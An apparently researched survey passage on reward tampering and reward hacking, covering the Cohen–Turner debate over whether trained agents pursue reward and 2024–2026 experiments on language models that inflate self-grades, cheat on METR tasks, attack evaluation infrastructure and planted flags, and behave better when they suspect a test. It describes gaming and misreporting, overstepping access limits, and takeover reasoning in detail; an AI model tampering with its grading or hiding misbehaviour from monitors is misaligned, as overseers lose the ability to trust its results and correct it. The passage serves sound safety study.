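A detector of this kind can work only if the predictor represents the true outcome. Christiano and colleagues infer that it does from its correct forecasts. But once a false picture covers the lens, the diamond's position no longer affects the video, so a predictor could forecast the video perfectly without tracking the diamond. The predictor would still have to represent the false picture, which may be enough to reject the plan. Roger and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their function dataset. A model might predict each test result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without working out whether the whole program is correct.

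Designers also need to find the representation without trusted labels for the hard cases. The ceiling helps show whether a detector does poorly for lack of those labels or because the model doesn't represent the outcomes well. On the stories, a probe trained with the true outcomes was almost perfect, so the information was present in a simple form, and the lower score of 0.86 reflects the difficulty of finding it without those labels. On the function dataset, even detectors trained with the true outcomes did poorly, so the model may not have represented the outcomes well.

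Probing for evidence of tampering partly avoids the second requirement, because it looks for signs of interference instead of the diamond. But it can't distinguish an AI system that fakes the measurements from one that successfully protects them against somebody else. The diamond scores don't fully test this weakness, because Roger and colleagues excluded from the final test any case in which the diamond was safe but at least one check would have reported it present even if it were gone.

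Roger and colleagues needed the true outcomes to calculate every score, and they also used them to choose which techniques to present. Designers with a real vault would know the true outcomes only for the easy cases, so they would need some other reason to expect a detector that works on those cases to work on the hard ones.

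## The dispute over whether trained agents pursue reward, 2022 to 2026

Most of the theory so far describes an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximize reward. Designers instead run a training algorithm that uses reward to adjust a policy, and the resulting agent may or may not aim at reward. A warehouse robot that earns reward for diamonds might come to want the reward, the diamonds or something else correlated with both. If it wants only diamonds, it has no reason to fake them for the camera.

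In 2022, one paper argued that advanced agents will probably pursue the reward signal itself, while another argued that trained agents don't pursue reward.

### A box that displays a number

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. If designers send the agent a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no later observation can refute that conclusion.

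Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers have made no mistake about what to reward, so any failure must come from the way the reward reaches the agent.

To maximise its reward, the agent has to work out where the reward comes from. The reward could equal the number on the box (the "distal" hypothesis) or the number the camera records (the "proximal" hypothesis). Both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

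The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a number on it in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9. The distal hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, predicts 0.4. The proximal hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera sees, predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9 and drops the distal hypothesis. The test always favors the proximal hypothesis because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

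The designers could hold up the paper themselves and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But an agent could keep the proximal hypothesis by adding the condition that the reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Each such exception makes the hypothesis more complicated, so an agent that favours simple explanations would find it less plausible. Cohen wants researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could make an agent ignore the hypothesis.

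### Six assumptions

Cohen went through the argument's assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

| What Cohen assumes about an advanced agent | His reason | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another has to work out what earns reward in each | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
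| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Ordinary progress in the field seems likely to produce such planners | Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't plan this way |
| It doesn't start out regarding the proximal hypothesis as far less plausible | An agent that already understands cameras and computers needs little more to represent it | Chess, where "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that runs the game |
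| Testing costs it little | A clever agent can usually find a cheap experiment | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | A rich set of actions probably includes one | Agents whose actions can't affect the outside world |
| It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible | Cohen considers this clear | He suggests no exception |

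Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the delusion-box example, an agent with 100 steps left had reason to try the box if it thought the chance of success was above about 0.7 per cent. With the same rewards, an agent that cares about only the next five steps would need a chance of about 12 per cent to run the paper test.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent tries to make its camera read a 1, and the last two make it dangerous. In an essay that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Raising the chance of permanent maximum reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ would still be an improvement. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and they conclude that humanity would probably not survive.

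One of the podcast's hosts asked why the agent wouldn't simply overwrite a memory cell. Cohen replied that people would notice and switch the agent off, so overwriting the cell helps the agent only if it can also stop them. Ring and Orseau's reward seeker protected its code for a similar reason. Cohen doubts that a weaker agent would tamper visibly, since people could still switch it off. His argument is hard to test on weaker agents because it predicts that they will often behave well.

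He thinks using other agents as guards wouldn't help. If the guards also want to control their own rewards, an advanced agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for staying out of its way. Two equally capable agents could cooperate too, since one defence against comets would protect both their rewards.

### Designs that break an assumption

Cohen doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. He encourages researchers to design agents that violate at least one of the assumptions, and he discusses several candidates.

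A short horizon gives an agent less reason to run tests or pursue long schemes. An agent that cares only about the next hour probably can't take over the world in that time. But it might break the clock that ends the hour, so designers also have to ask how long breaking it would take.

Cohen proposes combining a short horizon with a sealed room. The agent shares the room with an operator, communicates with her only in text, and cares only about rewards it receives before she leaves. The equipment ends the session early if information might leak out. The agent could still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from influencing what she does after she leaves. It could learn from earlier sessions without caring about rewards in later ones.

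A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result that any plausible model of the world predicts. Suppose three models predict rewards of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 for honest work, and 1, 1 and 0 for holding up the paper. Holding up the paper has a slightly higher average, 0.67 against 0.65, but the pessimistic agent still works honestly because it compares the worst predictions, 0 and 0.6. When every option looks bad, it asks a human mentor to act for it. Cohen says such an agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and he expects it could do better.

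Cohen's preferred option is imitation, in which an agent predicts what a person would do and then does it. Such an agent has no reward to secure. People have never taken over the world, so predicting that a person would do so would be a glaring error. Cohen acknowledges that other safety researchers disagree with him about how safe imitation is.

Quantilisation is meant to improve on imitation by choosing only from the highest-scoring fraction of what a person might do. Cohen points out that making this fraction very small can cause a problem. A cautious model of human behaviour might give a probability of one in a million to a plan that no person would carry out, because it can't rule the plan out. If the agent draws from the top one in a trillion, that plan has a million times the probability needed to fill the selection, and the agent becomes a maximiser again. A possible remedy is an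 imitator that withholds probability from behaviour it is unsure about and asks for another demonstration instead.

Cohen is less hopeful about inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers a person's goal from her recorded actions. The agent might conclude that she wanted to help people, or that she wanted human-like actions to appear in its records. The second goal would give it a reason to take control of the recording machine.

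### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner, a researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, attacked the premise that trained agents want reward in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. He directs his argument mainly at policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters by

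$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The reward $R$ determines how strongly the update favours the action $a$ that the agent took in state $s$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ needs only the state as input, and nothing in the formula requires it to represent $R$ or predict it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to put the rubbish away, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so no update has directly strengthened that action.

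Later, the robot becomes intelligent enough to understand the button. It predicts that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then leave rubbish lying around. If it cares about tidying up, it has a reason not to press. For the same reason, Omohundro's book-loving agent refused to become a book burner. Turner adds that the goal the robot protects came from training and need not be reward.

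Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they require the agent to explore thoroughly. Turner replies that an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He also argues that people learn from reward too, but this doesn't force them to cross the world for a drug they have never tried.

The REALab experiments fit this part of Turner's argument, since agents tampered only when the registers were close enough to discover. Turner accepts that an agent that presses the button by accident early in training will learn to press it again, so he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. Cohen has almost the opposite concern, expecting the agent to become dangerous once it understands the signal.

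Even if Turner is right, the button may not be safe. His colleague Quintin Pope says the robot might seize it to stop people from changing its values. The robot would then be interfering with the reward process to protect its current goal, and wouldn't care how much reward it received.

### Does training select for wanting reward?

One objection to Turner is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should eventually select agents that seek reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for the number of descendants they leave, yet most people don't make that their main aim. Training also favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then it will earn the same reward whether it seeks reward, the goal or red objects.

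Critics of Turner's essay pointed out that reward and the task rarely match perfectly. Suppose a supervisor mistakes four pieces of glass for diamonds, and the warehouse also contains 96 real ones. A robot that wants diamonds earns 96, while one that wants reward brings the glass too and earns 100. Training would then favour the second robot. But a robot that wants "whatever the supervisor takes for a diamond" would also earn 100, and it need not care about the reward signal itself. Errors in the reward push training away from the intended goal, but they don't always produce an agent that wants reward.

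On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen responded to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and can test a trait only in real lives, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world, he said, could test policies in imagined situations, including ones the agent has never encountered, and discard the policies that would earn less reward.

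He also proposed avoiding the word "reward". An agent that keeps encountering new video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should achieve. That observation reaches the agent by a physical route, which it may be able to interfere with. He finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to maximise it.

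Part of the disagreement is about wording. Cohen would say that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, while others would say it just wants to win. In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot has a huge built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis. The substantive question is whether training gives general agents such a bias, and neither Cohen's argument nor Turner's settles it.

Cohen's case is strongest for agents that keep learning what to do from feedback they receive while they work. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* contrasts these continual learners, which include people, with agents that only choose actions after deployment because their training has ended. An agent whose training has ended may never receive another reward, so the paper test would give it no information. Cohen accepts that such agents could exist but expects them to be of limited use in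 some settings.

### The best policy and the policy that training finds

Leo Gao's position is compatible with both arguments. He distinguishes the policy that would score best under a training algorithm from the policy the algorithm finds. If an agent runs on a computer inside its own environment, the highest-scoring policies include ones that set the reward register to a huge number. A sufficiently powerful training algorithm should tend to find these policies, but a weaker one may stop at a different policy, which may have goals of its own. Metoyer's agents show how far a trained policy can fall short of the best one, because they neglected a task worth more to them than the relief reward they were collecting.

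In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Gao also separates four behaviours that people often call wireheading:

| Gao's term | What the agent does | Is it specific to embedded agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Gets high reward from the real world in a way the designers didn't intend | No |
| Reward function input tampering | Makes the reward function see a false picture, for example by altering a sensor | No, but embedded agents can't escape the problem, because their reward functions see only part of the world |
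| Reward function tampering | Changes the reward function | Yes |
| Wireheading | Changes the signal that enters the learning algorithm, for example by setting the reward register | Yes |

Gao says that an agent that games its specification cares about the real world in the wrong way, while in the other three behaviours the agent doesn't care about the real world. He describes wireheading in his narrow sense as about as close as an embedded agent can get to maximising reward. He adds that an agent that changes its reward function hasn't necessarily changed its own goal, because it may never have adopted the reward function as its goal.

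One commenter on Gao's post argued that combining a world model with current values, the remedy proposed by Dewey, Hibbard, and Everitt and colleagues, prevents every form of tampering.

Another participant objected that an agent's present values can favour tampering. If a cleaning robot learned its values by predicting the rewards it would receive, and its model correctly predicts that breaking its camera will bring more reward, it will give that plan a high score. A system that took its initial values from a language model might also give a high score to typing a command that is supposed to make it feel wonderful. A world model alone therefore does not prevent tampering, and the first commenter then narrowed the claim to agents whose reward depends on hidden variables in their model, as in Hibbard's design.

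Turner accepts that AIXI would tamper, because it is defined to maximise reward. He doubts that realistic training leads towards AIXI, and suggests that the important factor may be how much of an agent's computation consists of searching through plans while it runs.

### What Turner withdrew

Turner first argued that an agent early in training wouldn't think about reward, so training couldn't reinforce such thoughts. He thought that by the time the agent understood reward, it would already have other goals. He withdrew this argument after seeing how developers train language models. These models read large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already know what reward is, and training could strengthen a tendency to seek it.

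In his follow-up on the language models of 2025, Turner considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He thinks a model may have been trained on text saying that intelligent AI systems always seek reward, and may act out that stereotype. He also expects that developers could easily make a model prioritise reward if they wanted to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimiser by itself. He objects to the claim that it does so by definition, which he attributes to the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

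*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI that changes its behaviour once it can take over its reward mechanism. This example is close to Cohen's move from the distal hypothesis to the proximal one, and it depends on the same assumption that the agent treats the mechanism as a candidate for its goal.

Turner's follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, mainly aims to stop people from counting every exploit as evidence against his view. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program is gaming the specification, and it may want only to pass the tests. In the discussion of the follow-up, a commenter raised a harder case, in which an AI system told to make a function run quickly interfered with the measurement itself by overwriting the timer so that it returned zero. But this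 doesn't show whether the system wanted the reward or a fast time on the display.

The same commenter asked whether models do no more than pass tests because most coding rewards are pass or fail, and whether a reward with many possible values would teach them to maximise it. Developers could check this by training otherwise similar models on each kind of reward.

A model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motive either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from its training text. It may also be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

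### Observations that would separate the views

Turner has said his prediction would be wrong if researchers published a credible result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning chose higher reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximise reward.

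He adds a separate prediction about the cause. To show that the system wasn't just acting out stories about AI, researchers could repeat the result with a model that had never read about AI, or remove the stereotype of AI from the model and check whether the behaviour persists.

The 70 per cent threshold suits a claim about an agent's main motive, but it is too high for judging safety. Designers could not trust a system that tampered on half of its opportunities, even though its behaviour would not refute Turner's prediction.

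Cohen's view would gain support if an agent with no history of tampering began to run small experiments that separated its feedback from its task, and then followed the feedback. His argument implies that this should become more common as agents plan further ahead and understand their equipment better. His view would lose support if an agent that met his first four assumptions could alter its feedback easily and safely but did not. This test requires the agent to believe that tampering is safe, because a far-sighted reward seeker might choose the honest option whenever it suspected a test.

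A more direct comparison would use two equally capable agents, one that discovered tampering by accident during training and one that never had the chance. If Turner is right, the agents should still differ once both understand how their rewards reach them, whereas Cohen would expect both to eventually try to control the reward signal.

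## Language models that can influence their own grading, 2024 to 2026

Turner and Cohen disagree about what training makes an agent want. Experiments with language models mostly address the simpler question of how often a model interferes with its grading when it has the chance. Researchers often call all such behaviour "reward hacking", which covers both tampering and gaming, so it matters what each model could access and what it did with that access. It also matters whether the grade was used to train the model. A test given after training doesn't change the model, so its behaviour there comes from habits or goals it already had.

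### From flattery to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks with exploitable flaws. The early tasks rewarded simple gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. In the last task, the model could change its own reward, which is called reward-function tampering. Some models that had learned the simpler tricks did this.

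Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, note that models in these studies rarely tampered with their grading, but that the tampering persisted despite standard remedies.

The result suggests that a language model that has learned to exploit small flaws in other tasks may tamper with a reward it has never touched. Agents in REALab, by contrast, had to come across the blocks before they could learn to tamper with them, and Turner's advice to keep the reward button out of reach early in training assumes that agents learn this way. For language models, designers who follow that advice would also have to remove the small flaws in other tasks.

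### A model that writes its own grade

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case with no barrier between the model and its reward. Developers increasingly ask language models to judge their own answers, and some use those judgements in training. Africa and Ting began by working out when an agent does better by controlling its reward than by doing its task.

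Their agent can't see the true state of the world, and its observed reward depends only on what it observes. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent has a tampering action $a_w$ that meets three conditions:

- It always produces the maximum observed reward of 1.
- No honest action has an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
- It is available in every state.

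The most an agent can ever collect is $M=1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and an agent that tampers at every step collects exactly that. Tampering now earns 1 and leaves a future worth $\gamma M$. An honest action $a$ earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and leaves a future worth no more than $\gamma M$:

$$Q(s,a_w)=1+\gamma M,\qquad Q(s,a)\le r_{\text{task}}+\gamma M.$$

Tampering is therefore ahead by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, which is always more than 0.

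With $r_{\text{task}}=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.9$, constant tampering is worth 10, while one honest step followed by constant tampering is worth at most 9.7. The 0.3 gap doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so an agent that maximizes only its next reward would tamper too. The short horizons that Cohen discusses protect against tampering only when tampering takes time to increase the reward.

The conditions are strong, because tampering must always be available, always work and carry no penalty. If each act of tampering carried a penalty of more than 0.3, an agent that earned 0.7 per step from honest work would do better to stay honest. But the conditions describe self-grading well. The model gives an answer $y$ and a grade $g$ between 0 and 1, and if $g$ is the reward, the model can always write 1.

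Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three arrangements:

| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The Honest and Selfgrade arms use the same prompts, including the request for a grade, so any extra grade inflation in the Selfgrade arm comes from the model's control over its reward.

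The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. The external score for a summary was ROUGE, which measures how much the summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Training ran for 500 rounds using REINFORCE, the algorithm in Turner's argument.

Summaries gave the clearest result. In the Selfgrade arm, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its external score was about 0.05. In the Control arm, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average external score, which was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade arm and 0.55 in the Honest arm, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the Selfgrade inflation. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the external score's scale, because even a good summary can share few words with the reference. A model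 that reasonably graded such a summary as good would look overconfident.

The Selfgrade arm inflated its grades on film reviews by about 0.20. The Honest arm showed no inflation on reviews or arithmetic, where right answers are clear, and sometimes graded itself too low. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed reward is more attractive when the task is ambiguous, but didn't test this.

Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades while still getting about 75 per cent of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as separate sources of reward. But in the Selfgrade arm, a correct answer graded 1 earned the same reward as nonsense graded 1. Mistral may therefore have stayed accurate only because training did not push it to become less accurate.

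A false grade of this kind counts as reward-function tampering because it corrupts the reward function's output, but it reveals little about the models' goals. Whenever a model happened to write a high grade, REINFORCE made high grades more likely, and Turner would predict the same for a model with no concept of reward. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that separating the grade from the reward removes the pressure to inflate it. Africa and Ting warn that this separation may not be enough for a more capable model, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

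### Does cheating spread?

Denison and colleagues' models moved from small exploits to tampering. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025) reported that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks could also begin to misbehave in situations unrelated to grading. The tasks came from the kind of reinforcement learning that a developer uses for its products.

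*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* tests whether learning to cheat in training leads to other misbehaviour, using openly available models, tasks and training software. Models consistently learned to cheat across a range of settings. Some evaluations then showed severe misbehaviour, but the rates were not consistently high. These independent results support the claim that learning to cheat can lead to other misbehaviour, but not that it reliably does.

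Models may learn to cheat from documents as well as from reward. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to cheat on its rewards, but didn't demonstrate how to do it. The models later cheated more or less depending on what the documents claimed. This fits Turner's suspicion that a model may act out what it has read about AI systems. A high rate of cheating in a test therefore doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning produced it.

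### A measurement that depends on what counts as success

Cheating can also make a test hard to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or by using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

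| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

Suppose a model honestly completes three out of ten long tasks, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success and 50 per cent (three out of six) if the evaluators exclude the cheating. Their choice could therefore determine whether tasks of that length fall above or below the model's horizon. Excluding the cheating also removed all the data for several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

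METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

In METR's examples, the model obtained hidden information about the tests in one task and about the expected answer in another. The grading program then scored the model's answers as designed, so these acts are closer to gaming than to tampering. They still differ from ordinary gaming because the designers had tried to keep the information from the model. METR wasn't training the model on these scores, so the model must have already had the tendency.

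### Attacking the equipment around the task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents most often did so to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI then tested whether its models would attack the infrastructure running an evaluation. It gave them the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of security exercises in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI also planted a flag in the evaluation infrastructure, which was outside the assigned target but easier to break into.

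OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the planted equipment in 55.4 per cent of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3 per cent of attempts, so there were many failed attempts in which it might have taken the easier route of attacking the equipment. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards for the test, so these results do not describe normal use.

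OpenAI hadn't trained Astra on planted flags, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks during training. The result is therefore some evidence that the effects of that training generalised. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers only two planted services in one kind of exercise.

An agent that takes a flag from this equipment breaks into part of the system around the reward process. It leaves the scoring rule intact, so this isn't reward-function tampering. An agent that breaks in to copy an answer might also change the score, but this test doesn't measure whether it would.

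Other developers have tested models on problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and the earlier Opus 4.6, with and without an instruction not to cheat:

| Model and test | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, impossible coding problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
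| Opus 4.6, impossible coding problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, impossible computer-use tasks | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Opus 4.6, impossible computer-use tasks | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Anthropic ran these tests separately from training. The instruction lowered the rate in three cases and coincided with a higher rate in the fourth. The figures combine different kinds of cheating, so they don't give a separate rate for tampering. They are also weak evidence of how often models cheat in ordinary work, where a model can usually succeed honestly.

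### Putting the grader out of reach

The secure feedback assumption is easier to satisfy for a programming task than for a personal assistant, because designers can grade finished code somewhere the model can't reach. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tests models on long engineering projects and checks their work with a separate program that uses its own clean copy of the code.

Across 14 models, 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent) contained an attempt to get a higher score without doing the engineering. Some of these attempts were tampering; for instance, one model edited part of the evaluation system to hide changes it wasn't allowed to make. None of the tampering raised a score, because the checking program didn't rely on anything the model could alter.

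Separating the grader did less to stop gaming. Eight attempts earned some reward before the evaluators set their scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Returning publicly available designs instead of producing new ones scored little more than the task's baseline. The model with the highest rate of attempts, 5.3 per cent, ranked in the middle, so the weakest models weren't the only ones to cheat.

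The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same idea to training, where a successful exploit would do more harm because the reward would reinforce it. The developers ran each proposed code change in a separate environment, so that changes the model made to its own workspace couldn't carry over to the grader. They also removed files that might reveal the reference solution. When work passed the tests, another model checked it for signs of cheating, and anything it classed as a successful hack earned no reward.

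The separate environment protects the grader from tampering, and cleaning the files removes one opportunity for gaming. The judge is meant to catch any gaming that remains, such as code that passes the tests without doing what the task requires. But because the judge's verdict affects the reward, training may favour cheating that the judge misses, as it did with Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector. The Beam developers also looked for suspicious successes and for nearly identical code that received different grades, which might reveal such cheating.

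### Do the tests invite the behaviour?

A sceptic could say that these experiments find interference because researchers set up the conditions for it. They put the grader within the model's reach, choose very hard or impossible tasks, and sometimes don't explain what they want. If interfering is the only way to get a high score, a model that does it may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

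Uuk and colleagues give this objection some support. They assessed 19 studies of behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. Three team members independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, covered the whole of that behaviour and had results that would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last point. The team rated the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible" on the basis of two studies, and noted that researchers hadn't confirmed that reward hacking emerges under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which excludes GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

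Unclear goals are a serious problem in some tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* places language models in small grid worlds without telling them their goal or how they earn reward. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 13.26 and an intended reward of 3.41, so the bucket that makes plants look watered had inflated its score. But the gap doesn't show that the model used the bucket in order to inflate it. An agent set on tampering could have collected about 55.

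A high score can also be misleading. In the world with the tile that may freeze the agent, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high intended reward because it didn't disable the tile. But its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and, when the tile froze it, concluded that it had picked the item up.

The same work includes a direct test of the objection, using a boat race in which an agent can earn reward by stepping back and forth instead of completing laps. This is gaming, since the reward process works as built. Without a stated goal, Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the intended reward. Telling it to complete laps raised the score to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the goal, and the researchers conclude that ambiguity isn't the main cause of the failure. But stating the goal closed 31 of the 57 points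 between the two models, which suggests that ambiguity explains much of it.

The UK AI Security Institute found an even larger effect of wording in tests that appear in Astra's system card. It simulated difficult cybersecurity evaluations in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These attacks count as tampering only if they targeted the reward process, which they may not have, but their rate depended heavily on a few words in the instructions. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

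**Suggestive prompts** are easier to rule out. The system prompt in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) doesn't mention evaluation, monitoring or oversight, so it doesn't hint at tampering. The designers still provide the opportunity, because the agent has files and tools and can come across weaknesses in the scoring while it works.

Artificial opportunities to tamper with grading probably raise the rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's 55.4 per cent comes from problems that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, with an easier target placed nearby. *OWE-Bench* gave models engineering projects that they could at least partly complete, and they attempted tampering in 1.3 per cent of trials. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation and looked for many kinds of serious misbehaviour, most of it unrelated to grading. It flagged 0.135 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses and 0.063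 per cent of Astra's. These figures measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they give no reason to expect ordinary users to see rates close to those in the hardest tests.

The objection does less to explain differences between models or training methods within the same test. Africa and Ting used identical prompts in two arms, and grades were more inflated in the arm where the grades set the reward. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra faced the same planted flags, and only one attacked. If the setting alone caused the behaviour, these results should have been alike. A better reading is that the setting provides an opportunity and training affects whether the model takes it. These tests don't show how often real work provides such opportunities.

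A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6 per cent of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests weak evidence about the model's aims. In the planted-flag test, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was intentionally impossible. When a model often reasons this way during an evaluation, OpenAI treats the evaluation as similar to one the model has already seen in training.

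When OpenAI excluded the replayed coding tasks in which either model showed signs of suspecting a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. METR had anticipated this difficulty in June, when it wrote that a later model that cheated far less openly than GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI could detect such behaviour.
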